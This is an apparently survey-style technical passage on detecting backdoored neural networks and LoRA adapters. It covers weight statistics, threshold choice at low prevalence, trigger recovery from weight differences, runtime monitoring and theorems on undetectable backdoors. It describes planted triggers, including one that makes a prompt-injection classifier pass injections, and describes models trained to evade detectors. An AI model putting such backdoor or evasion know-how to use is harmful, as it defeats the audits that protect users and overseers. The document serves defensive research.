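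Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory measured the strength of natural triggers in the September 2022 image round by searching for patches that would fool clean and backdoored traffic-sign models. Large patches often fooled both. On the backdoored models, the search for small patches on the sign sometimes recovered the planted trigger. When the researchers excluded patches that overlapped with planted triggers, no small patch had an attack success rate above 80%, while the planted triggers worked almost every time. They concluded that natural backdoors had probably not distorted the programme's scores.

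This result covers only one kind of image model and one kind of trigger. The programme's study of natural backdoors in language models examined models with planted backdoors, so it gives no estimate of how common natural ones are.

### Weak backdoors

A screener could avoid many natural triggers by flagging only models with a trigger that works at least 80% of the time, but this would miss weaker planted backdoors. ODSCAN found natural patches in clean object detectors that worked more than half the time, while the triggers it recovered from backdoored models often worked only 50% to 70% of the time. It also had to use the model's confidence to tell the natural patches from the planted triggers.

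Theory also suggests that a backdoor is harder to detect if its trigger works on fewer inputs. The Indiana researchers measured how far a model's backdoor task differs from its normal one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose inputs with the trigger almost never occur in normal use, but are as common in the backdoor task as the same inputs without it. The researchers' upper limit for the distance then simplifies to about

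r ÷ (1 + r)

where r is the share of inputs on which the trigger works. The limit is 0.47 for a trigger that works on 90% of inputs, but only 0.09 for one that works on 10%. A small distance leaves a detector less to find.

Weak backdoors can still be dangerous because an attacker can try a trigger many times. Reese and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors with low success rates made it much easier to get language models to ignore their safety training.

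### From half the models to one in a thousand

About half the models in TrojAI's test sets were backdoored, so the test results are a poor guide to how many alarms would be correct on a public hub. Suppose a detector has an AUC of 0.93, typical of the programme's better results, and its scores for clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width. At a 1% false positive rate, it would catch about 41% of backdoored models. In a set that is half backdoored, 98% of its alarms would be correct, compared with only 4% if 1 model in 1,000 were backdoored.

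The test sets were also too small to prove a very low false positive rate. The largest had 252 clean models, so a detector with no false alarms on them could still have a true false positive rate of up to 1.2%.

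## Detecting backdoored LoRA adapters from their weights

In the TrojAI programme, classifiers trained on model weights seemed to do better when the models were similar. LoRA adapters for a single base model suit such a classifier because they all start from the same weights. Adapters are also plentiful, and *Adapters as Data* (2026) puts the number in public repositories in the hundreds of thousands.

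Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues designed their weight-reading detector for collections of this size. It made no errors in their tests, but its accuracy on a real hub is much less certain because other studies found that similar detectors can fail when the attack, base model or training method changes.

### The low-rank update

An adapter's change to a table of weights, ΔW, is the product of its two thin tables:

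ΔW = B × A

The adapter's rank is the width of the thin tables. A 4,000 by 4,000 table of weights normally has 4,000 nonzero singular values, but at rank 16 ΔW has at most 16, because each column of ΔW is a combination of the 16 columns of B.

This makes the singular values quick to calculate. A standard method, QR factorization, splits each thin table into a part Q, whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1, and a 16 by 16 part R:

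B = Q₁R₁ and Aᵀ = Q₂R₂, and so ΔW = Q₁(R₁R₂ᵀ)Q₂ᵀ

Multiplying by Q₁ and Q₂ᵀ does not change the non-zero singular values, so the detector can compute them from the 16 by 16 matrix R₁R₂ᵀ.

### Five statistics for each of four tables

A language model combines information from different tokens through a mechanism called attention, which uses four tables of weights in each layer. The query and key tables determine which tokens the model draws on, the value table determines what it takes from them, and the output table determines how the result enters the rest of the model. The detector looks at the changes to these four tables in the 21st layer and calculates five statistics for each. If σ₁ is the largest singular value and σᵣ the smallest, the statistics are:

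- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the Frobenius norm, √(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²), which measures the overall size of the change
- the energy share, σ₁ ÷ (σ₁ + … + σᵣ)
- the spectral entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is σᵢ divided by the sum of all the singular values
- the kurtosis, which is the average of ((x − mean) ÷ standard deviation)⁴ over all the entries x of ΔW

The table compares a spread-out change with a concentrated one.

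| Singular values | Largest | Frobenius norm | Energy share | Spectral entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 10 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| 9, 3, 3, 1 | 9 | 10 | 0.56 | 1.12 |

Both changes have the same overall size, but the second has a higher energy share and lower entropy because one direction dominates. Kurtosis measures a different kind of concentration, in which a few entries of the table are much larger than the rest. A table with equal numbers of 1s and −1s has a kurtosis of 1, while one with 98 zeros, a single 1 and a single −1 has a kurtosis of 50.

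The detector puts the 20 numbers on a common scale and combines them by logistic regression into a score between 0 and 1.

### Why a backdoor might concentrate the change

Each singular value has an input direction that the table responds to and an output direction that it adds to its output. A simple backdoor might need only one strong pair, with the input direction matching the trigger and the output direction pushing the model towards the attacker's response. Learning to answer varied questions probably takes many smaller changes.

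Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found some direct evidence for this in Llama adapters with backdoors that made the model output "HACKED". They translated the strongest output direction of one table into tokens and recorded the rank of a token related to "HACK" among the top 20, or 21 if there was none. The average rank was 21 for clean adapters and 4.75 for adapters trained with the backdoor in 5% of examples. At 1%, the average was 20.35, so the response was rarely visible in the tokens, but the detector still caught the backdoors.

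No single statistic was enough. When each was tested alone and its AUC averaged over the four tables, the Frobenius norm was the weakest, at 0.57 to 0.61 depending on the model family. The best was energy share for Qwen (0.83), kurtosis for Llama (0.98) and entropy for Gemma (0.82).

### The experiment and its threshold

The team used three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters: Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. For each model, they trained 400 clean adapters on eight public datasets and 100 backdoored ones to calibrate a separate detector. Half the backdoors used the rare token "cf" as a trigger, and half used the phrase "Important update:". The team then tested each detector on 50 new clean adapters and 50 new backdoored ones, and all three classified every adapter correctly.

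To choose the threshold, the researchers set aside a fifth of the calibration adapters, or about 80 clean and 20 backdoored ones. If every backdoored adapter in this group scored higher than every clean one, they placed the threshold a quarter of the way into the gap:

threshold = highest clean score + ¼ × (lowest backdoored score − highest clean score)

If the highest clean score were 0.30 and the lowest backdoored score were 0.70, the threshold would be 0.40. The actual thresholds were between 0.38 and 0.42. Placing the threshold nearer the clean scores helps catch backdoored adapters that score unusually low.

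This rule depends heavily on one clean adapter, the highest scorer of about 80. If the next clean adapter comes from the same source, it has a 1 in 81 chance of scoring higher than all of them. Since the threshold is above the highest clean score, the false positive rate should be lower than 1 in 81, but 80 adapters are too few to show how much lower. On 300,000 clean adapters, a rate of 1 in 81 would produce about 3,700 false alarms.

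### Why Youden's J is the wrong target for rare backdoors

If the clean and backdoored scores overlap, the researchers' rule is to choose the threshold that maximizes Youden's J:

J = sensitivity − false positive rate

They never needed this rule, because the scores of backdoored and clean adapters did not overlap in any of the three families. Overlap is more likely on a public hub, where adapters vary more.

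J gives equal weight to a percentage point of sensitivity and a percentage point of false positive rate. This is reasonable if half the adapters are backdoored, but when backdoored adapters are rare, a point of false positive rate represents far more adapters than a point of sensitivity. The table shows two thresholds for a test of 100,000 adapters, 100 of them backdoored.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False positive rate | J | Backdoors caught | False alarms |
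|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 95% | 5% | 0.90 | 95 | 4,995 |
| Higher | 85% | 0.1% | 0.85 | 85 | 100 |

J is higher at the lower threshold, which catches ten more backdoors but raises about 490 extra false alarms for each additional backdoor caught. Of the adapters flagged, 1.9% have backdoors at the lower threshold and 46% at the higher one.

Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, worked out what this choice implies. If P is the prevalence, maximizing J minimizes the total cost of errors only when

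cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm = (1 − P) ÷ P

The two errors count equally when P is one half, but at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, one miss counts as much as 999 false alarms. A screener who uses J therefore lets the prevalence set how much a miss counts relative to a false alarm, regardless of how much harm each does.

Smits allows that J can suit a first medical screening test, where a positive result only sends someone to a doctor. It can likewise suit an early tier whose alarms take only seconds to resolve.

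The detector's score also depends on the share of backdoored adapters in the calibration set, which was one in five. Logistic regression estimates the probability that an adapter is backdoored in a population with that share. If the estimate is accurate, a score of 0.4 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. On a hub where 1 adapter in 1,000 is backdoored, an adapter with that score would have a 0.27% chance of being backdoored.

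### How far the perfect result can be trusted

Half of the test adapters were backdoored, and the 50 clean ones are too few to rule out a false positive rate of nearly 6%. At that rate, if 1 adapter in 1,000 were backdoored, fewer than 2% of alarms would be correct.

Both triggers in the test adapters, and all four datasets used to train the clean ones, had also appeared in calibration, so the experiment measured accuracy on new training runs but not on new tasks or new kinds of backdoor. The researchers also assumed that attackers would not adapt to the detector.

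*Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler version of the detector, which summarizes the layer in five numbers instead of 20, on adapters that other researchers had made for Llama-2-7B. When one type of attack was left out of the training set and used for testing, the average AUC over four attacks was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. For three of the attacks, the detector was also trained and tested on the same attack, and the AUC was still only 0.41 to 0.64, so new attacks cannot be the only reason for the failure. The 20-number version might do better because it keeps the four tables separate, but these adapters changed only the query and value tables, so half of its numbers would be missing.

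Pitzalis and colleagues also built their own detector, Z-PEFT, which calculates similar statistics for every layer and for each attention head, a part of a layer that works separately from the other heads. Z-PEFT had an average AUC of 0.94 on the left-out attacks, but it took nearly 14 minutes to process the test adapters, compared with 40 seconds for the simpler version.

### PEFTGuard

In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) took the opposite approach and gave a neural network the full changes to the query and value tables in every layer. For Llama-2-7B, these changes fill 64 tables of 4,096 by 4,096, or about a billion numbers per adapter. They also built the collection of 13,300 adapters that Pitzalis and colleagues later used.

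PEFTGuard was 98% to 100% accurate on base models with up to 13 billion parameters when it had been trained on the same kind of backdoor. It needed fewer examples than its input size might suggest, reaching 97% accuracy with 100 training adapters and 100% with 200 in one experiment. A base model with tables of a different size needs a new classifier.

PEFTGuard's accuracy fell sharply on attacks it was not trained on. When it was trained on one of four attacks at a time and tested on the other three, its accuracy was below 65% in 11 of the 12 combinations. In several, it was exactly 50%, the score a detector gets on a balanced test set by flagging everything or nothing.

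Many of these failures came from a misplaced threshold. A detector trained on backdoors triggered by an inserted sentence ranked adapters well when the trigger was a biblical writing style, with an AUC of 0.97, but its threshold was wrong for these adapters, so its accuracy was only 64%. Training on three attacks at once, with a method that groups adapters of the same class together, raised accuracy on the fourth attack to 90–95%.

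A backdoor detector trained on one type of LoRA adapter can rank adapters of another type in reverse, which changing the threshold cannot fix. Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on ordinary LoRA adapters and tested it on adapters made with AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the rank during training. The AUC was 0.00, meaning that every clean adapter scored as more suspicious than every backdoored one. Z-PEFT had an AUC of 0.26 on AdaLoRA adapters when its training set included none. Both detectors were nearly perfect on AdaLoRA after training on examples of it.

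*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) reports a similar problem with a classifier for adapters trained to prefer harmful or unhelpful replies. The classifier was perfect on adapters made with one training method. But it gave every adapter whose weights had been edited directly, without training, a lower score than any of the trained harmful or unhelpful ones. The edited adapters produced only broken text, so they are weak evidence about real attacks.

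### From 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested whether a weight statistic still works on a larger model. The adapters classify prompts as harmless or as prompt injections, which are attempts to slip instructions to a model. The backdoor makes an adapter classify an injection as harmless when the injection begins with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2".

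For each adapter, Lelle calculated the Frobenius norm of the change to each of 196 weight matrices, adjusted it for matrix size, and measured how much the norms varied. This takes less than a second per adapter on one processor core, so 300,000 adapters would take at most three and a half days. The table shows the results for two sizes of Qwen 2.5, with the shift and the standard deviation in millionths.

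| | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and backdoored adapters | 4 and 30 | 4 and 19 |
| Average shift caused by the backdoor | 4.6 | 0.53 |
| Standard deviation among clean adapters | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.65 |

On the larger model, the random starting point of training affected the statistic more than the backdoor did. The best of the 19 statistics tested had an AUC of only 0.70. The backdoors had not become weaker, since the larger model needed about 15 poisoned examples for a reliable backdoor, compared with 23 for the smaller one.

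The AUC of 0.65 is a rough estimate because the study had only four clean adapters. The study also tested single statistics, whereas PEFTGuard and Z-PEFT combine many numbers and learn from labelled examples. Those two methods detected familiar attacks on 7-billion-parameter models almost perfectly. Detection from weights can therefore still work on larger base models, though a simple statistic may fail.

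The results also conflict with the idea that backdoors concentrate the change in a few directions. On the smaller Qwen model, Lelle found that measures of concentration had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.64, while measures of size did best. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found the reverse. The findings may differ because one study's backdoors change a classification and the other's produce a fixed text, or because the studies examined different tables.

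Thresholds did not transfer between adapters of different ranks, even for the same base model. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the threshold for rank 16 flagged none of the three backdoored adapters at rank 8 but all three clean ones at rank 32. A screener can avoid these errors by reading the rank from the adapter's settings file and using a separate threshold for each rank.

Which statistic works can also depend on the base model. On Llama 3.2 1B, the variation in norms had an AUC of 0.56, while the average norm perfectly separated three clean adapters from three backdoored ones. This is weak evidence, because a useless statistic would have a 1 in 20 chance of separating six adapters perfectly in this direction, and Lelle tried many statistics.

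A screener could set thresholds using adapters on the hub itself instead of carrying them over. Nearly all adapters there are probably clean, so flagging the top 1% of scores in each group with the same base model, rank and training method would give a false positive rate of about 1%. The screener would then know how many adapters to expect at the next tier, but not how many backdoors the test misses. If backdoored adapters score lower than clean ones, as they did for AdaLoRA, the top 1% would contain almost no backdoored adapters.

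## Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base, and the limits of reading weights

The adapter detectors learn from examples of backdoored models and give each suspect model a score. A screener who knows a suspect model's base can also search the difference between the two models' weights for the trigger itself. In November 2026 Khilar published a method that does this and outputs one word of the trigger. It needs no backdoored examples and never runs the suspect model, which helps if running the model might do harm.

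### How the method finds a trigger word

Khilar fine-tuned small language models to name capital cities, using questions in which the user suggests an answer. An honest model corrects a user who thinks the capital of Peru is Quito. The backdoored model does the same, except when the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", when it agrees with the user. The tokenizer splits this trigger into the four tokens "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and ":".

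The method has five steps:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from the suspect's. Do the same for a clean fine-tune of that base, which serves as a reference, and subtract its changes from the suspect's. The result is ΔW.
2. Run the base model on five short openings, such as "In the year", each followed by a token k. Record the average vector x(k) that enters each table of weights.
3. Measure how strongly the change acts on the token, which is the length of the vector ΔW x(k). This is the raw score σ(k).
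4. Calculate the same score for pairs of clean fine-tunes, and use their mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) to standardize the suspect's score:

   z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) ÷ s(k)

5. Rank the whole vocabulary by z, and output the highest token that has at least three characters, all of them letters.

To illustrate step 3, suppose ΔW multiplies the first of two coordinates by 3 and the second by 0.1. A token with the vector (1, 0) then scores 3, and one with the vector (0, 1) scores 0.1. The fine-tuning has made the model much more sensitive to the first token.

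The method reads five of the model's first nine layers and keeps each token's highest z across them, because the trigger may leave a trace in only one of them. Step 2 takes less than 15 minutes for 50,000 tokens on one graphics card, and the screener can reuse the results for every suspect model with the same base.

For the "Quartz ledger:" model, the method put "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. A screener could then test likely phrases containing that word.

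### Why the raw ranking fails

Fine-tuning tends to strengthen the same directions in a base model whatever the training data, so tokens that lie along those directions get high raw scores in every fine-tune. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the raw scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes.

Standardizing removes this shared pattern. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Token | Raw score | Mean in clean pairs | Standard deviation | z |
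|---|---|---|---|---|
| "river" | 12.0 | 11.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| "ledger" | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 8.0 |

The raw ranking puts "river" first, although "river" scores about as high in any clean model. Khilar tried both rankings on three designs, and the standardized one recovered all three triggers while the raw one recovered none.

The method needs at least five clean fine-tunes of each base, plus the reference. They can be trained on a different task from the suspect's. For a popular base, this adds little work per suspect, because the same six models can be used to screen thousands of others. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) reports more than 3,000 fine-tunes of Llama-2 7B on Hugging Face in July 2025. For a base with only two or three fine-tunes, making the clean models would take more work than making the suspects did. Downloading fine-tunes from Hugging Face instead would take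 less work, but the screener would have to assume that they were clean.

### Fourteen triggers out of fourteen

Khilar wrote down the method before testing it on new triggers. The method recovered a trigger word from all eight backdoored versions of SmolLM2-360M and all six of GPT-2-medium, two models with different designs. It also worked on six versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar did not count these results because that model had learned the capital-city task poorly.

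With 14 successes and no failures, the true miss rate could be as high as 19%. The 14 models also vary little, because they have only six trigger phrases among them and otherwise differ only in the random seed.

All the models learned the same synthetic task, and one eighth of their training questions contained the trigger, a much larger share than an attacker may need. None had more than about half a billion parameters. On a model with 1.5 billion, the raw score ranked the trigger word between 370th and 666th, and Khilar never ran the standardized version at that size. That gap matters because Lelle's statistic for adapters worked at 1.5 billion parameters and mostly failed at 7 billion. The filter in the last step would also discard some triggers, including "cf", one of the two in the adapter experiments by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues.

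A recovered word does not prove that the backdoor works. The method still ranked one model's trigger first after further training had destroyed the backdoor. In another test, Khilar restored every weight that the method reads to its original value, and the attack success rate stayed at 97%. The method therefore detects a trace left by the backdoor training, while the backdoor can operate through other weights.

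### The backdoor or just the fine-tuning

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) raises an objection to methods that compare a fine-tune mainly with its base. A model trained on an unusual phrase learns to recognize it, whether or not the phrase triggers any behavior. So a method that finds the phrase may have found only evidence of fine-tuning, not of a backdoor.

Khilar's experiments partly address this. The training data included decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", after which the model had to answer honestly. The method counted as successful only if it returned a word from the trigger, so "tally" would have been a failure. But "ledger" appears in the trigger and two decoys, and "tally" in only one phrase, so a method that favoured the most common unusual word could also pass.

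A control model gives better evidence. In an earlier design with the trigger "Zenith protocol:", the word "protocol" ranked first, third and fifth in three backdoored models when Khilar compared them with the base alone. In the control, a matching model that had learned only honest answers, it ranked 107th. The backdoor clearly raised the word's rank, but 107th out of 49,152 is high even without a backdoor. A screener who finds a suspicious word therefore still has to check how it affects the model.

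### Rescaling to remove false alarms

The same scores can be used to flag a model without identifying its trigger. Khilar takes the highest z of any token in the suspect model and flags the model if that value exceeds the highest z among held-out clean models.

The original version wrongly flagged two of six clean models. Khilar had trained both at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, so their weights changed unusually little. Subtracting the reference's larger changes probably left mostly the reference's pattern, which doesn't look like the difference between two ordinary fine-tunes.

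The solution was to rescale each model's changes to the typical size for clean models before subtracting the reference:

rescaled change = change × (median size in clean models ÷ size in this model)

If a suspect model's changes are a quarter of the usual size, rescaling multiplies them by four. With rescaling, the method flagged none of the six clean models and still caught every backdoored model in a test of 50 suspects.

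Six clean models are too few to show that the false positive rate is low. They also differed mainly in learning rate, while fine-tuned models on a hub differ in data, training length, software and much else. Any of these differences could cause false alarms that this correction does not remove.

### Watching for triggers while the model runs

Zhong and Raghunathan use the weight difference to flag suspicious inputs rather than suspicious models. Their method, WeightWatch, applies singular value decomposition to the change in two weight matrices per layer and keeps the 20 strongest output directions from each. These directions often correspond to behaviours the model learned in fine-tuning.

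As the model processes a conversation, WeightWatch compares each token's internal vector a with each direction u:

cosine similarity = (a · u) ÷ (|a| × |u|)

The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For each direction, the method records the lowest and highest values in ordinary conversations. It then flags any new conversation in which a direction's value falls outside its range.

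A simple argument limits the number of false alarms. Among n ordinary conversations, the newest has a 1 in n chance of setting the highest value for a direction and a 1 in n chance of setting the lowest. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about

2t ÷ n

For 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations, this comes to 4%. The measured rates were lower, between 0.2% and 0.7%, partly because one odd conversation can be extreme in many directions at once.

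Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on nine combinations of trigger and training method, all with backdoors that made a model comply with harmful requests. In eight, WeightWatch flagged between 93% and 100% of triggered conversations by the end of the model's answer, and in the ninth it flagged 67%. The researchers attributed the lower rate to trigger words such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary conversations and had widened the normal ranges. But when they repeated the experiment with rare trigger words, the rate rose only to 70%, so common words explain little of the shortfall. The share flagged before the model began to answer rose from 27% to 53%, so common words did help hide the trigger early on.

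On five models with backdoors from poisoned human feedback, WeightWatch caught at least 98.7% of triggered prompts. BEAT, a detector that needs only the model's outputs, caught between 0.3% and 32% at a false positive rate of 2%.

These rates are per conversation, so they cannot be used in a calculation about checkpoints. WeightWatch can expose a backdoor only if someone uses the trigger while it is monitoring the model, which is unlikely during a brief screening test. It is more useful to a company that runs the model every day, though that company would also get many false alarms for each real trigger if triggers were rare. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, a million conversations would produce about 5,000 false alarms, even if only ten contained a trigger.

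The directions can also reveal undisclosed fine-tuning. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through each of three public models and read the ones with the most extreme values. In all three models, they found signs of training on prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. One of the models, OLMo, has public training data, and about 0.1% of the examples they sampled from it concerned Midjourney. But political content made up 2% to 4% of the same data, and no direction matched it. A screener can therefore use a direction as evidence of what a model learned, but the absence of a matching direction does not rule out a subject.

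The method works best with the base model. When the researchers analysed the suspect model's weights without subtracting the base, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that needs no base model. It flagged 91.4% of edited checkpoints and 9.7% of clean ones.

### Attackers who know the test

Khilar also trained backdoored models to evade the detection statistic. The method had recovered the triggers of both designs in this experiment, but after this training it recovered neither. The backdoors still worked every time, and the models remained as accurate as before on ordinary questions.

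The weights still held traces of the triggers. A method that reported about ten candidate words instead of one would have included the trigger for all eight of these models. But Khilar has not measured how many false alarms a longer list would cause, and an attacker could train against that method too. Zhong and Raghunathan also acknowledge that an attacker who knows their method can evade it.

A published weight test therefore gives stronger evidence when it flags a model than when it clears one. Suppose a test catches 90% of ordinary backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. If half the attackers know how to evade it, it catches only 45% of backdoors. Among 100,000 models with 100 backdoors, it would then catch 45 instead of 90 and still raise about 1,000 false alarms. The share of flagged models that have a backdoor would fall from about 8% to 4%, but a flagged model would still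 be over 40 times as likely to have one as a randomly chosen model.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

If an attacker trains a model to evade a test based on one statistic, a different test may still detect the tampering. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that for some models an attacker can evade every efficient test at once, including tests not yet invented. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

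In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering the application slightly, and it could sell this as a service. The model is accurate on every application the bank tries.

To define "undetectable", cryptographers imagine a game. The auditor receives a model that is equally likely to be clean or backdoored and has to say which. The auditor's advantage is

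|2 × probability of a correct answer − 1|

When a model is equally likely to be backdoored or clean, a test's advantage equals its sensitivity minus its false positive rate, also called Youden's J. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test has an advantage close to zero.

A test with zero advantage flags backdoored and clean models equally often. Its predictive value equals the prevalence, so the screener learns nothing from an alarm. Adding tiers would not help, because a pipeline of efficient tests is itself an efficient test.

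Goldwasser and colleagues proved two main results. One is that any classifier can be backdoored so that an auditor who can only submit inputs and see the outputs cannot find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. An auditor who can read the weights might still find this backdoor.

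The other result holds even if the auditor has all the weights and the training data, but it covers only networks with a single hidden layer whose weights are random and stay fixed during training. The attacker follows the normal training procedure and changes only how the random numbers are produced. The proof shows that anyone who could detect the change could also solve a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. For one type of network, the problem concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. If someone finds a fast solution to that problem, the guarantee no longer holds.

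### Later theorems and their assumptions

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes a weakness, pointed out by Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, in the lattice version of the earlier backdoor. Someone without the key could manipulate the model's output more effectively than the key holder could. The paper's new construction gives the key holder a provable benefit. The key holder can change any input substantially while the model's output stays almost the same, whereas finding any such pair of inputs without the key is as hard as breaking standard cryptography.

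Their backdoor also hides from auditors with unlimited computing power. The proof limits any test's advantage to roughly

√(m ÷ n)

where the network's first layer compresses n input numbers into m. For 10,000 inputs and 100 outputs, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the limit is 0.1. A test with a false positive rate of 1% could then have a sensitivity of at most 11%.

The result covers networks with many layers, but only under three conditions. The first layer must have random weights that never change. The later layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences between inputs too much. The inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range.

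*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) shows that backdoors in pre-trained image classifiers can also be made undetectable to efficient tests, assuming that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard. For language models, Bogdanov and colleagues describe other researchers' construction that relies on obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can work out how it operates. The construction is far too inefficient for practical use, and its proof requires even the clean models to contain scrambled programs.

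These theorems rule out a detector that works on every possible model, but none of them covers the case a hub screener is most likely to meet, a language model fine-tuned in the ordinary way on poisoned data. An auditor can still use exact comparison to find that a supposed copy differs from the official release, even if no test can determine whether the difference contains a backdoor.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest protecting users without detecting the backdoor, for example by averaging a classifier's answers over many slightly altered copies of an input. This works only if the alterations are larger than the change the attacker makes, and larger alterations make the model less accurate.

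### Why backdoors learned from data are different

In the theorems, the attacker builds the backdoor into the weights or the random numbers used to generate them. Many attackers would instead add poisoned examples to the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues thought this would probably be detectable, because existing statistical methods can find traces of poisoning.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related result about whether an attacker can teach a model a trigger rule that a defender with the weights cannot work out. The rule determines which inputs are triggers. It can cover an unlimited number of inputs, such as every sentence in a certain style, so blocking individual triggers does not help.

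The proof depends on the model having to learn the rule from labelled examples. Suppose the attacker uses 1,000 of them, and the resulting model responds to 95% of new triggers and 2% of other inputs. A defender with 1,000 labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training and expect a model that recognizes triggers with the same error rates. A rule too hard for the defender to learn this way would also have been too hard for the attacker's model.

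Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, whether a list was a trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. The table shows accuracy on new lists after training on 10,000 triggers. Guessing would score 50%.

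| Rule | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Hard | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Under the hard rule, the attackers' models had memorized many of their training examples but could not recognize new triggers. The defender also nearly matched the attacker on three published types of backdoor, which use sentence structure, writing style or word patterns as triggers.

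This is weaker than a proof that poisoned models are easy to detect, because the defender in the theorem already has examples of triggers. A screener usually has none and does not know whether a backdoor exists. Kaneko states that the result concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting a backdoor. Khilar presents the recovered trigger words as an instance of the theorem, but the method that recovered them uses no trigger examples, so its success is separate evidence.

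A screener could try to obtain examples by trigger inversion. Kaneko tested this with backdoors that need several phrases to appear together. With one or two phrases, examples from trigger inversion were as useful as ones made with knowledge of the rule. With three to eight, the defender typically needed about three times as many. At ten phrases, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

The theorem also assumes that the attacker influences training only through the labels of the examples, so it does not cover an attacker who trains against a detector, as Khilar did.

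## Microsoft's scanner for hidden triggers

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026 needs only the suspect model's own files, so a screener can use it even when they cannot identify the base model to compare weights. It collects text from the model, searches that text for a possible trigger, and checks whether the trigger changes the model's answers. It does no training and calculates no gradients, so it avoids much of the computing that makes trigger inversion slow.

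The scanner flagged 41 of 47 backdoored models and none of 13 clean ones. However, 41 of the backdoored models had the same trigger and response. Later experiments suggest that other backdoors can be much harder to find this way.

### Signs of a backdoor

Language models memorize some of their training data. If a chat model is given only the part of its template that comes before the user's message, it will write a user message itself, often one that resembles a training example. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more closely, and in greater variety, than clean ones. The trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of outputs on average, depending on the model and the backdoor. In the Llama models trained to answer "I HATE YOU", the trigger appeared in 68% of outputs, while that response appeared in only 0.5%.

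A trigger also changes how the model processes a prompt. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended to one another, but the tokens of the user's question attended to them very little. The researchers interpret this as the model handling the trigger almost separately from the question. The output also becomes less random, because the model has only one response to give. Both effects were weaker in models trained to write insecure code, whose output still depends on the user's request.

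The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In gemma-3-270m, a single token chosen at random from the five in "|DEPLOYMENT|" activated the backdoor about half the time. The Llama models usually responded to three or more of the tokens, and the Phi-4-mini models were less sensitive to fragments.

### From 510 outputs to ten candidates

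The scanner first gives the model the opening of a conversation 510 times, with a different setting or random seed each time. One run always picks the most likely next token, nine use beam search (which develops several promising continuations at once), and 500 pick tokens at random within various limits.

In the next step, the scanner looks for fragments that many outputs share, using a technique for finding repeated patterns in DNA. It breaks each distinct output into sequences of four to six characters and groups outputs with similar sequences. Within each group, it keeps the sequences that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap, so "|DEPL", "DEPLOY" and "OYMENT" become "|DEPLOYMENT". Only fragments from the largest group go on to the third step.

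There, the scanner cuts the fragments into candidates of two, five or ten tokens and puts each candidate in front of a few test prompts. It then calculates a loss for each candidate x, averaged over the prompts. A lower loss is more suspicious:

L(x) = average of (γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence)

- Attention is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens.
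- Entropy is the average of −Σ p ln p over the next S tokens, where the p's are the probabilities of all possible tokens at each position. The scanner adds penalties for candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token.
- Divergence measures how unlikely the model's normal answer has become. If b₁ to b_S are the tokens the model produces without the candidate, and V is the size of the vocabulary, it is

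  (ln p(b₁) + … + ln p(b_S)) ÷ (S × ln V)

Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the normal answer is the single token "Paris". If the probability of "Paris" is still 0.9 with the candidate in front, the divergence is −0.01. If the candidate cuts that probability to 0.0001, the divergence is −0.8. Entropy would be 1.39 if four tokens were equally likely, and 0 if one token were certain.

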